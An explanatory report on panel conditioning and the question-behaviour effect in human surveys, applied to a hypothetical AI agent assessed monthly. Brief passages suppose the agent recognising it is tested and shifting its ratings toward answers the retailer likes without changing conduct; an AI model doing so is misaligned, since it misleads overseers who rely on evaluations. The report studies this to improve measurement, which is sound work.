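# Panel conditioning and the mere-measurement effect as precedents for reactivity in repeatedly tested AI

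## How a test can change what it tests

Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier rounds of a repeated survey on a respondent's later answers, attitudes or behaviour. A related finding is the question-behaviour effect (also called the mere-measurement effect), in which asking people about an action changes what they then do. Both are forms of reactivity, which is any change in the answers or behaviour of a person or system caused by measuring it. Researchers have worried about reactivity in people for roughly a century. The same worry now applies to AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, because some keep records from one session to the next. Direct experiments on such agents are scarce, so most of the argument has to rely on evidence about people, or about models within a single conversation.

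### A year of monthly assessments

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer customer complaints. The agent can save notes and read them later. On the first of every month for a year, the retailer gives it the same 20-item value assessment. (An assessment is one administration of a questionnaire, interview or behavioural test.) Each item is a statement that the agent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Item 7 is "A customer should hear about a fault even if he has not noticed it." In January the agent rates item 7 at 3 and averages 3.4 over the 20 items. In December it rates item 7 at 5 and averages 4.1. Why did its ratings rise?

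The agent's work may have changed it. It dealt with several hundred complaints, some of them about faults that a salesman had kept quiet. It saved notes on how badly those cases went, and it now tells customers about faults sooner. In that case, the change would have happened without any assessment.

The assessments may have changed the agent. After rating item 7 in February, it saved a note that customers should hear about faults. When a customer wrote in about a scratched table in March, the agent retrieved the note and also mentioned a known weakness in the legs. The new habit is real and would show up in the retailer's logs, but the agent picked it up from answering item 7.

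The agent may instead handle complaints in December exactly as it did in January, with only its ratings having changed. Its notes may contain its old answers or hints about which answers the retailer likes.

Or the score wobbled. A model asked the same thing twice need not give the same answer, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists the reasons: random sampling of words, floating-point arithmetic that varies between runs, and silent updates by the provider. (A silent update is a stretch of the word "noise". If the provider swaps the model in June, the retailer has had a different respondent since June.)

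A model's answer to a single item can vary considerably when the item is repeated. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of the valid pairs. Averages are steadier. For 35 items that recur across questionnaires with the same response scale, the models' mean scores correlated at .915 between the two administrations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least .965 across independent conversations. So a jump on item 7 between two months is weak evidence of change, much weaker than a steady climb in the 20-item average. But these correlations mostly show that models keep their order relative to one another. To know whether a rise of 0.7 is unusual for this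 agent, the retailer would have to run the assessment many times from the same starting state and look at the spread of scores.

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave models some of the same value-choice scenarios again after three to four weeks. It defines retest reliability as the number of matching choices divided by the number of retest pairs, and interprets a low value as random instability. That interpretation is reasonable for a model with no memory, but for an agent with a year of notes, a low value could equally mean that the agent has changed.

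*Maybe I Will Just Send a Quick Text…*, a study of distracted driving, found that drivers reported less distraction in the second round than in the first, and that the intervention being tested did not account for the drop. The researchers thought that time alone, the baseline questions, or the drivers' knowledge that they were in a study might explain it, but their design could not separate these explanations. Unlike a driver, an AI agent can be copied exactly, along with its memory store. If an engineer made such a copy, called a fork, and gave the assessments only to the original, the fork would still learn from its work but would not pick up anything the assessments add.

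### What survey researchers mean by panel conditioning

A survey panel is a group of people whom researchers interview repeatedly, and each round of interviews is called a wave. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* describes a panel of Austrian voters in which, by the wave after the 2024 election, some members had taken part in up to 23 waves and others had joined only recently. The retailer's agent is like a panel with one member and twelve waves.

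Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) point out in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that social scientists usually assume measuring respondents does not change them. If the assumption is false, researchers may misjudge whether people changed between waves, by how much, and which people did. Researchers disagree about how often it is false. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little evidence of panel conditioning in Pew's own national panel.

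Conditioning can produce real change, which alters an attitude or behaviour, or reporting change, which alters only the answer given. Yan and Eckman (2012), in *Panel Conditioning*, give an example of each. People who know that a panel will ask them about the candidates may start paying attention to the race. People who have learned that a "yes" to a question about recent purchases brings a string of follow-up questions may start saying "no", although they shop as before. Survey answers alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of change apart, but Yan and Eckman could do so by comparing respondents' claims about unemployment benefit with government records of who received it.

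The log of how the agent handled complaints serves the same purpose as those records. If the agent's score on item 7 rises and it also discloses more faults in comparable cases, the change is real. If the score rises but disclosure doesn't, a change in reporting is more likely, though the agent may have met few cases in which item 7 mattered. "Attitude" here means a tendency that shows up across different wordings of a question and in what the agent does, and it implies nothing about inner experience.

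The question-behaviour effect is a change in what people do after they are asked about it. In *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. Because the students reported their own exercise, the result cannot show whether they exercised more or only said they did. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) found a small average effect across many tests.

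*MTI* (2026), a system for profiling the temperament of AI agents, uses "reactivity" in a different sense from this report, to mean how far a model's output varies with phrasing, framing, setting or the presence of an observer. This is sensitivity to the present situation, so a model can be highly reactive in this sense even if no earlier assessment has affected it.

### Being watched, and guessing what the researcher wants

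People often confuse panel conditioning with an older idea, the Hawthorne effect, which is named after Western Electric's telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1933, a selected group of workers there raised their output while under intensive supervision as part of a research programme. The usual explanation is that people who know they are being studied form beliefs about what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. People now apply the term to almost any side effect of research. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) reviewed 19 studies, some of questionnaires and some of direct observation. Twelve showed a statistically significant effect of some kind, but the reviewers did not think the results reflected a single effect. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and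 colleagues (2022) complain that authors often leave the term unclear or undefined. The term is useful here in its narrow sense of a reaction to being observed at the time.

Demand characteristics are the cues participants use to work out what a researcher is looking for. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea after noticing how helpful his subjects were. They believed in science and tried to play the "good subject". The concept is in the textbooks, but in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) found only seven studies dedicated to it outside the laboratory, and only one was an experiment.

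Even at its first assessment, in January, the retailer's agent might show evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is probably testing it. It might also infer from the items that the retailer wants a candid agent, and shift its ratings towards the answers it expects the retailer to approve of, which is called socially desirable responding. Neither effect depends on earlier assessments. If the agent shifted its ratings to the same degree every month, all twelve scores would be too high, but the line would be flat. Reactivity can explain a climb only if earlier assessments affect later ones.

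Panel conditioning and reactions to present observation can overlap. Notes on six earlier assessments could make the seventh easier to recognise as a test. The agent would then react more strongly to present observation because of past assessments, so this belongs under panel conditioning. In principle, the retailer could check for this by deleting every note about the assessments, which would remove a reaction that depends on those notes but not one that depends only on the current test.

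### What a language model carries from one month to the next

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use answering a question does not alter them. To produce text, the model takes in a stretch of text called the context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that a user or program has supplied. From the weights and the context it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Write W for the weights and C for the context. The chance that the model rates item 7 at 5 is then

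P(5 | W, C)

and, apart from the small computational variations mentioned above, only the random draw remains.

Now suppose the retailer resets the agent before each assessment, so that it starts with the same weights, the same instructions and no notes. W and C are the same in December as in January, so P(5 | W, C) is the same too. The December score may still differ from January's by chance, but the eleven earlier assessments cannot have conditioned it. A forgotten interview may still influence a person, but earlier assessments have no influence on a reset model. This follows from how the system works, so no experiment is needed to show it, provided that the reset is genuine. If the provider trained the model on transcripts of the assessments, W would change. A leftover chat history would change C, which is why *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*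 advises researchers to repeat an instrument in independent sessions.

Resetting a model between assessments doesn't prevent effects within an assessment. By the time the model reaches item 8, its answer to item 7 is part of the context. Just asking a model a question can also change its internal state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that questions about length and formality shifted the researchers' readout of a model's emotional state in the same way as a question about emotion did. But a reset model goes through the same sequence every month, so these effects, too, bias the level of its results without producing a trend.

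The argument fails if the agent has a memory store, which is a set of files or a database where it can save notes in one session and retrieve them in another. The agent typically has one tool for saving and one for looking up, as in *Memory in the Loop* (2026), where "remember" and "recall" tools supplement a context of limited length. *BeliefShift* (2026) describes a wider move towards systems that build up a history with their users, sometimes over months. The context in December can then contain text that the agent wrote in February, so earlier assessments can affect later behaviour.

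Notes can also change without any assessment. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. If the retailer looks in December and finds an emphatic note about disclosing faults, the summariser may have added the emphasis.

### Three premises

McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *Research participation effects*, use the example of asking someone how often he cycles. The question may lead him to think about cycling and then to cycle more, if he owns a bicycle. If he has no bicycle, the effect is much less likely, because a link in the causal chain is missing. Any proposed mechanism of reactivity in an AI agent needs a complete chain as well, and three premises have to hold:

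1. The assessment leaves a trace, meaning anything that can affect a later assessment or action: text in context, a stored note or altered weights.
2. The trace is active when the agent later answers or acts.
3. The trace shifts that answer or action as the mechanism predicts.

One proposal is that agreeing with item 7 in February commits the agent to disclosure, so its later ratings and conduct favor disclosure more.

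There may be no trace. The agent may have saved nothing in February, or the retailer may have reset it. The agent may also have tried to save a note that was never stored. One version of the store in *Memory in the Loop* skips a new note that closely resembles an old one, but the tool still returns "saved". Such a filter would probably drop monthly notes on an identical questionnaire.

An agent may also store a note and never retrieve it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of memory in personal agents, found that retrieval-based stores rarely brought an applicable preference into the agent's input before its first choice, even when they held one. If the February note stays in the database while the agent answers a complaint about a table, it cannot affect the reply. In other settings, retrieval works often enough to matter. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased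 memories degraded the commands that agents sent to other software more than the mere presence of memories did. This held for every model tested, and the drift persisted when a separate memory framework decided what to store and retrieve. Those memories came from planted conversations, not assessments, so the result supports the second premise in general but provides little evidence about questionnaires.

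Finally, the trace may be active without having the effect the mechanism predicts. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear human example. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger, and some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. Of those who read this cue, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of the control group. But the cued group gave 35 cents on average and the control group gave 32, a difference that was not statistically significant.

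In AI models, even the direction of the effect can vary. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question on the same topic. The two versions of each conversation differed by only one token (a word or piece of a word), so any difference in the second answer had to come from the first. Across 22 models, the first answer left a consistent internal signal, but its effect on the second answer varied widely. In three models further trained to follow instructions, strengthening the signal pushed the second answer the opposite way for 14 to 49% of questions. In one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the figure was 96%, and changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) reversed the sign of the circuit that reads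 the signal.

Armstrong's result comes from single conversations, with no month between the questions and no memory store, so applying it to the retailer's agent is an inference. If it does apply, the agent could retrieve the February note in December and rate item 7 lower because of it. That would still be reactivity, because the assessment would have changed the answer, but it would be evidence against the commitment mechanism.

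## Panel conditioning in surveys: how it is detected and how large it is

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who was promoting the panel as a new way to study opinion, asked whether repeated interviews might change what people think. The question is hard to answer because nobody can know what a person interviewed in January would have said in June without that first interview. Researchers have to compare panel members with other people, and much of the work on panel conditioning has gone into finding a comparison group that is similar enough. More than seventy years after Lazarsfeld raised the question, Warren and Halpern-Manners still thought that social scientists worried too little about it.

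### Why a fresh sample is not enough

The basic estimate takes the panel's average at some wave and subtracts the average of a fresh sample, meaning people from the same population who are answering for the first time:

conditioning estimate = panel mean − fresh-sample mean, both at the same date

Because both groups answer at the same date, an election or a price rise should affect them equally and cancel out in the comparison. Dropout still affects the comparison, because the people who leave a panel are rarely a random selection.

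Suppose half the residents of a town are keen on politics and read political news five days a week, while the other half read it one day a week, so the average is 3 days. In January a researcher recruits a panel of 100, with 50 of each kind. The questionnaire bores people who don't care about politics, and by June 35 of them have left, along with 5 of the keen ones. The panel's average is now (45 × 5 + 15 × 1) / 60 = 4 days, while a fresh sample averages 3. The estimated conditioning effect is therefore +1 day, as if the interviews had made people read more, although nobody in the town has changed their habits.

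Now suppose the January interview did have an effect, and every remaining panel member reports one day fewer in June than they otherwise would have. The keen report 4 days and the others report 0, so the panel's average is (45 × 4 + 15 × 0) / 60 = 3 days, the same as the fresh sample's. The researcher would conclude that there is no panel conditioning, even though the interview lowered every remaining member's answer.

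The usual correction is weighting. If the researcher knew who was keen, he could restore the right balance by counting each of the 15 remaining indifferent people three times. But he probably knows only their age, schooling and region, and if the keen and the indifferent are alike on all three, weighting by them won't restore the balance.

The Austrian voter panel had to rely on statistical adjustment of this kind because it had no independent fresh samples, only newcomers recruited to replace people who left. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* compares people who answered the wave after the 2024 election by how many waves they had completed, holding age, education, political interest and several other characteristics constant. It looks at seven signs of careless answering or hardened attitudes, including "don't know" answers, identical answers to every question in a grid, extreme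 attitudes and very fast responses. Most of the grid-based signs were measured with immigration questions that the panel had already asked in 18 of its 23 waves, which made any conditioning more likely to appear.

Only one of the seven, the chance of failing an attention check (an item that instructs the respondent to pick a particular answer), varied with experience. Each extra wave was associated with a drop of 0.3 percentage points, or 6 to 7 points between a newcomer and a veteran of 23 waves. This may not be conditioning, since people who take part 23 times were probably careful to begin with. The newcomers were also not new to surveys, because the study recruited them from a commercial pool whose members sign up to answer questionnaires. The analysis concerns the quality of the answers, so it would not show whether the panel had changed what Austrians think about immigration.

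### How much can dropout explain?

Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, worked out how much of a gap dropout could produce at worst. Let S be the share of remaining panel members who say "yes" at their second interview, and F the share of the fresh sample who say "yes" at the same date. The missing quantity is F\*, the share of the remaining panel members who would have said "yes" if this had been their first interview. Then

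S − F = (S − F\*) + (F\* − F)

The first bracket is panel conditioning, since it compares the same people with and without an earlier interview. The second is the effect of dropout, since it compares those who stayed with the whole population. Nobody can observe F\*, because everyone who stayed has had an earlier interview, but its possible values are limited.

In November 2003, 1,510 members of a Dutch internet panel were asked whether they knew what campylobacter is (a bacterium that causes food poisoning), and about 19% said yes. Two years later, 18.8% of them had dropped out. Of those who remained, 28.1% said yes, against 21.9% of a fresh sample of 891, a gap of 6.2 points. Dropout explains as much of the gap as possible if everyone who would say yes at a first interview stayed. Then F\*, the share of remaining members who would say yes at a first interview, is 21.9/81.2, or 27.0%, and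 conditioning accounts for only 1.1 points. If instead all the dropouts would have said yes, F\* is 3.8% and conditioning accounts for 24.3 points. The effect therefore lies between 1.1 and 24.3 points, and the lower bound is not statistically significant.

That range is defensible but too wide to be very useful, so Das and colleagues added assumptions to narrow it. One assumption was that dropout distorts the results equally at both dates. They could measure the distortion at the first date because the people who later dropped out had answered then. Under this assumption, conditioning accounts for 5.9 of the 6.2 points.

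The range is narrower when fewer people drop out. Another question was whether people had ever heard of Stichting Pensioenkijker, a Dutch foundation that informs the public about pensions. A year later, after 10.7% of the panel had dropped out, 16.5% of the remaining members said yes, compared with 11.3% of the fresh sample. Even under the worst-case assumption about dropout, conditioning accounted for a statistically significant 3.9 percentage points of that gap. Das and colleagues suggest that the question prompts some people to learn more before the next survey. But some may have said yes without learning more, since anyone who had answered the question a year earlier had heard of the foundation from the questionnaire.

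Three of the four knowledge questions showed an effect. The exception was salmonella, which 97% of people already knew about. Das and colleagues found no significant effect on questions about eating meat, satisfaction with one's pension or Turkey joining the European Union, among others. But the standard errors were mostly between 1.5 and 3 points, so the tests could have missed effects of a few points. For example, the share of people who had thought about their pension in the past year was 3.9 points higher in the panel than in the fresh sample, but the difference was not significant.

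### Comparing people who stay with people who will stay

Overlapping panels allow a better comparison. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, became a rotating panel in 2006. A new group now starts every two years and is interviewed up to three times, two years apart, so each wave includes both newcomers and people who have been interviewed before. Halpern-Manners used this overlap in a 2013 dissertation supervised by Warren, and the two later published the analysis with Florencia Torche.

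He compared the 2008 answers of people who had started in 2006 with those of people who were just starting. The 2006 group had already lost its dropouts, so to match it he kept only the newcomers who came back in 2010. This left 1,536 experienced respondents and 1,581 newcomers. In the invented town, he would compare the 60 remaining panel members with the newcomers who will answer again next time, and three-quarters of each group would be keen.

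Halpern-Manners tested 297 items. With that many tests, chance alone should produce about 15 results below the usual 5% threshold and 3 below the 1% threshold. He found 35 and 21. After a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, 18 items still differed at the 10% level, or about one in sixteen. These are some of the items he reported:

| Item in the 2008 wave | First interview | Second interview | Corrected p-value |
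|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give information about own phone | 7.9% | 1.2% | below 0.01 |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 43.6% | 53.5% | 0.02 |
| Is divorced or widowed | 21.6% | 25.9% | 0.04 |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 60.8% | 67.1% | 0.06 |
| Refuses to report income | 6.1% | 4.3% | 0.08 |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 30.8% | 34.9% | 0.10 |
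| Knows where radioactivity comes from | 79.4% | 84.8% | 0.21 |
| Knows whether antibiotics kill viruses | 59.4% | 65.6% | 0.25 |

A ten-point difference on a question about race policy, after one interview two years earlier, is large. But the pattern is hard to predict, because other contentious questions showed no difference, and the science items are suggestive only because several of them moved in the same direction. Some of the differences look like improvements in the data. People who have met the interviewers before seem more willing to give their income and phone details, and they reported more adults and visitors in the household.

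As a check, Halpern-Manners ran the same comparison on 19 items that were new in 2008, which neither group could have answered before. After correction, the groups did not differ on any of them. That supports the design, although most of the 19 items were about jobs and pay. The two groups may still have differed in health. Newcomers who died in 2009 dropped out of the comparison because they could not return in 2010, while experienced respondents who died that year stayed in. The experienced group may therefore have been slightly frailer, which could explain part of the difference in widowhood.

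### Assigning the earlier questions at random

Researchers who run their own panel can avoid most of this by assigning questions at random. Dropout should then be similar in each group unless the questions themselves make people leave. In a small experiment, Halpern-Manners gave members of an internet panel different questions at the start and asked everyone the full set either a month or a year later. All of them had taken a survey before, so a difference between the groups had to come from the particular questions they were first asked.

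Pew Research Center did this on a larger scale with its American Trends Panel, whose members answer about two online surveys a month. After a survey on news habits in November 2019, Pew randomly chose 1,000 members to receive no more questions on the subject until August 2020. It invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about news. In August, both groups and a newly recruited group taking its first survey answered the same questions.

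Pew expected any real change to be upward, because questions about news might make people curious about it. It found no significant increase on any of its five measures, but it did find a decrease. Among members who had taken few news surveys, 57% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those who had taken many. The two longer-standing groups did not differ on how often they discussed politics, but 24% of new recruits gave the top answers, compared with 18% of the less-surveyed members.

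Comparisons of recruits from different years, and of voting records before and after people joined, produced results consistent with the experiment's. Joining the panel did not change turnout, though it seemed to make people slightly more likely to register to vote.

Pew concluded that conditioning does little harm to its estimates, but this depends on how one interprets the seven-point drop. Pew thinks that people overstate how closely they follow the news until they trust the researchers, which would make the lower figure more accurate. It acknowledges that the drop could also come from tired or hurried members, in which case the lower figure would be less accurate. There was no record of what these people read or watched, so the experiment shows that repeated questions changed the answers by seven points, but not whether the answers became more accurate.

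### What makes the effect larger

Halpern-Manners's experiment is the most direct evidence on timing. The effects were strongest when the surveys were close together, and when the questions were about past events that are hard to recall on the spot. But a short interval is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect. The General Social Survey effects appeared after two years. In the Dutch study, the knowledge questions showed effects after one or two years, the longest gaps in the study, while questions on other subjects showed none after a month or two.

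So the subject seems to matter at least as much as the interval. An unfamiliar topic leaves more room for change. At the first interview, most Dutch respondents did not claim to know what campylobacter was, while nearly all said they knew what salmonella was. Pew Research Center makes the same point about attitudes. A survey about religion is unlikely to change someone's view of God, but a question about an unfamiliar politician might prompt them to look that politician up.

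The number of earlier waves is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because much of the change can come between the first wave and the second. In Pew's experiment, members who had taken few news surveys already showed the full drop in discussing politics, whereas the drop in following the news grew with repetition. The Austrian analysis is limited for the same reason: if people change only once, after their first wave, respondents with 3 waves and 23 waves will look alike, and a comparison by number of waves will find almost no effect.

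### When the first answer may be the wrong one

Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that people report fewer symptoms and less distress when they are asked again. In a large American survey of mental illness, for example, the share of people who reported *ever* having had a disorder fell at the second interview. The true share cannot fall, so one of the two interviews must have been wrong. The pattern is traditionally called the "attenuation effect", which implies that the later reports are the inaccurate ones. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018), argue instead that the first report is inflated.

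The researchers tested for panel conditioning mainly by assigning participants random starting dates. In one study, law graduates preparing for the bar examination kept a daily diary of their mood and physical symptoms for 44 days, from five weeks before the exam until a week after it. Other graduates first filled in the same form two weeks before the exam, the day before it, or a week after it. If earlier reports don't affect later ones, newcomers and diary-keepers should give the same answers, on average, on the same day.

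The newcomers and the diary-keepers often gave different answers. Two weeks before the exam, the newcomers' morning anxiety was 0.82 standard deviations higher than the diary-keepers', a large difference by the usual convention. The diary-keepers had reported less morning anxiety on day 8 than on day 1 (by 0.47 standard deviations), although the exam was a week closer. But on the eve of the exam, the graduates in the two groups reported similar anxiety, and the study found no effect on reported study time.

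One reason to think the first report is the unusual one comes from a second study, in which premedical students began their diaries on seven different dates. Each group's first report was higher than the reports around it, but its later reports matched those of the groups that had already started. If people had toned down their answers a little more each day, students on their third diary would have continued to answer differently from students on their eighth, and they did not.

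That rules out a gradual decline, but it doesn't show which reports are accurate. Suppose newcomers average 2.4 on an anxiety scale and everyone with experience averages 2.0. The true level might be 2.0, with first reports 0.4 too high, or 2.4, with all later reports 0.4 too low. The difference between the groups is the same in both cases.

To choose between these, Shrout and colleagues compare the reports with what people would be expected to feel. The diary-keepers' anxiety rose towards the exam and fell sharply afterwards, as expected. But people who filled in their first form a week after the exam, when most were on holiday, reported morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary-keepers did. It seems more likely that these newcomers overstated their anxiety than that they were still so tense. This is the best argument for initial elevation, and a fairly good one, but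 it relies on a judgement about what is plausible, and the group had only 23 people.

A third possibility is that keeping a diary really does calm people down, in which case the later reports would be accurate. Shrout and colleagues tested this with college students, some of whom rated their roommate's distress instead of their own. Filling in a form about a roommate should not calm the roommate, yet first ratings of roommates were also higher than later ones, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for the students' own distress. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) were not persuaded, because people partly read their own feelings into others, so a student who had calmed down might see a calmer roommate.

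Anvari and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They recruited people online and randomly assigned them to answer on two occasions or only on the later one. When both occasions included the same anxiety scale, a day apart, first-time respondents averaged 2.36 on the second day and repeat respondents 2.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. In another experiment, repeat respondents answered other questions on the first day, including some on how calm they felt, and saw the anxiety scale only on the second. The groups did not differ. If taking part calmed people, the repeat respondents should have scored lower in this experiment too.

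So the elevation seems to be tied to the particular items rather than to surveys in general. Another experiment by Shrout and colleagues fits this reading. Students who switched to the exam diary after a week on what they believed was an unrelated health diary showed no elevation at that point, while students starting their first diary that day did. However, only 44 students switched, and they had chosen to. Anvari and colleagues also found elevation in people who had typically completed more than twenty other surveys. Shrout and colleagues suspect that people give less extreme answers as they get used to a measure, but nobody has established the cause.

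The effect is largest for unpleasant feelings and physical symptoms, and smaller or absent for pleasant feelings. When Anvari and colleagues asked about symptoms over the past two weeks, in surveys two weeks apart, the differences were only 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. Their personality scales showed no significant elevation.

Other researchers have failed to find the effect even for mood. Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, compared each person's reports over time, but Anvari and colleagues object that real changes in mood could have hidden an elevation. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* also reports no elevation. However, *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that answers on the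 first day of a diary differed from those a week later, although the researchers had expected no difference. The effect is probably real for unpleasant feelings, but a researcher can't assume that it will appear in a given study or how large it will be.

If first reports are inflated, much ordinary research starts from a baseline that is too high. Shrout and colleagues calculated the effect for the premedical students, whose physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after it. If the report before the exam had been their first, the expected fall would have been 0.52 standard deviations, nearly three times as large. For the same reason, an untreated group in a medical trial can seem to recover, and doctors may attribute this to a placebo effect. Randomisation still protects the comparison between treated and untreated patients, because both groups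 start too high.

The basic estimate of panel conditioning has the same weakness, because it counts any difference from a fresh sample as error in the panel, and a fresh sample consists entirely of first reports. The difference can show that experience changes answers, but researchers still have to decide which answers to believe, as Pew did when it preferred the lower figures. Where there is no outside record, they can discard the first report or let people practise on the questionnaire before the study begins.

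The retailer measured its agent's rise of 0.7 from January, the agent's first assessment. No one has shown initial elevation in a language model, and a model that the retailer resets each month cannot have it, because every assessment is its first. An agent that keeps notes could answer differently once it has seen the items. If its January ratings were too high for this reason, the true rise would be larger than 0.7. The human evidence gives little reason to expect this, because the retailer's items about values are more like personality scales than reports of anxiety. The retailer could easily check by seeing whether the trend is the same without January.

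## The question-behaviour effect: whether asking changes what people do

Most of the evidence about panels concerns what people said, with no outside record to check it against, but studies of the question-behaviour effect often have such a record. Researchers ask some people about an action, such as voting, giving blood, attending a screening appointment or buying a product, and then check whether they do it more often than people who were not asked.

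### Predictions that make themselves true

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the first demonstration of the effect in 1980. He asked some people to predict how likely they were to do certain things, then compared what they later reported doing with the reports of people he had not asked. According to the summary in *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), 31% of those who had made a prediction did the socially desirable things, compared with 4% of the others. For undesirable things, the figures were 40% and 68%.

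People tend to predict that they will behave well, and making the prediction can lead them to behave better. Sherman called this "the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction". Suppose half of the people he asked predicted that they would do a good deed. That forecast would be 46 percentage points above the 4% rate among people who weren't asked, but only 19 points above the 31% rate among those who made a prediction, because predicting the deed made people more likely to do it.

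Greenwald, Carnot, Beach and Young tested the idea on voting in 1987. They asked some students whether they intended to vote the next day, and those students were more likely to vote than students who were not asked. They thought the effect in their second experiment was large enough to change the outcome of an election. However, Smith, Gerber and Orlich failed to replicate the effect in 2003, and when Wilding and colleagues pooled eight tests on voting, the average effect was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

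In a separate line of work in marketing, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein reported in 1993 that measuring people's intentions to buy a product changed what they later bought. The effect on computer purchases was stronger among people who had never owned a computer. Marketing researchers called this "mere measurement" and usually asked about intentions ("Do you intend to…?"), while Greenwald's successors called theirs "self-prophecy" and usually asked for predictions ("Do you predict that you will…?"). The two groups adopted the common name "question-behaviour effect" only in 2006.

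### What an effect of 0.06 means

A study of flossing counts days and a study of vaccination counts people, so reviewers have to put both on a common scale before averaging them. The usual scale is the standardised mean difference:

effect = (mean of the group with questions − mean of the group without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. Suppose people in a city exercise for an average of 120 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 100 minutes. An effect of 0.06 would mean the questions add 6 minutes a week. For yes-or-no actions, reviewers convert the odds to the same scale. If half of a group would get a flu vaccination anyway, an effect of 0.06 raises the share to about 52.7%, or one extra vaccination for every 37 people questioned. If only 10% would get one anyway, the share rises to about 11%. Sherman's result of 31% against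 4% is an effect of about 1.3 on this scale, more than twenty times as large as 0.06.

The figure of 0.06 comes from Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, who updated an earlier review of health trials by Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*. Three other reviews covered health along with shopping, voting and charity: those by Wilding and colleagues, by Wood and colleagues, and by Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*. Their averages differ by a factor of more than four:

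| Review | What it covers | Tests | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | Published and unpublished studies of any behaviour | 104 | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) |
| Wood and colleagues | Published studies that asked for intentions or predictions | 116 | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |
| Wilding and colleagues | Studies of any behaviour, with almost any kind of question | 94 | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
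| Rodrigues and colleagues | Randomised trials of health behaviour | 33 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Miles and colleagues | The same, updated to July 2018 | 43 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |

(Spangenberg and colleagues reported their average as a correlation of .137. The 0.28 is Wilding and colleagues' conversion.)

Asking people about a behaviour seems to change the behaviour itself, not only how they report it. Miles and colleagues found the same average effect, 0.06, whether researchers observed the behaviour or people reported it themselves. In Wood and colleagues' review, the average was 0.25 for observed behaviour and 0.19 for reported behaviour, but the difference was not significant. Spangenberg and colleagues found larger effects in self-reports, but the effect on observed behaviour was clearly positive.

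### Why the averages differ

The type of question is part of the explanation. Wilding and colleagues found average effects of 0.25 for questions about predictions and 0.23 for questions about intentions, but only 0.07 for questions about past behaviour. Wood and colleagues left out studies that asked only about the past, so their average came from studies that used the more effective questions.

Study quality also matters. The tests that Wilding and colleagues classed as randomised controlled trials averaged 0.07, compared with 0.20 for those they classed as non-randomised. They also sorted the tests by risk of bias, which comes from flaws such as participants knowing which group they were in or researchers reporting only some of the outcomes. Low-risk tests again averaged 0.07 and the rest 0.20. The average for randomised trials falls between the estimates of the two health reviews, so the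 broad reviews and the health reviews disagree much less than they appear to in the table.

Wood and colleagues found larger effects in the laboratory, where the average was 0.38, than in the field, where it was 0.17. But 91% of the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately after the questions, compared with 4% of the field studies, so the effects of setting and delay are almost impossible to separate. If a student has just predicted that he will choose fruit, and the same experimenter then offers him fruit or cake, he may feel that he ought to keep his word. That would be a real change in behaviour, but a health service could learn little from it about the effect of posting a questionnaire.

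In some of their studies, Spangenberg and colleagues also counted a stated intention or a signed commitment to act as behaviour, which others would not. When an intention question changes the answer to a later intention question, the effect is closer to panel conditioning than to a change in what people do.

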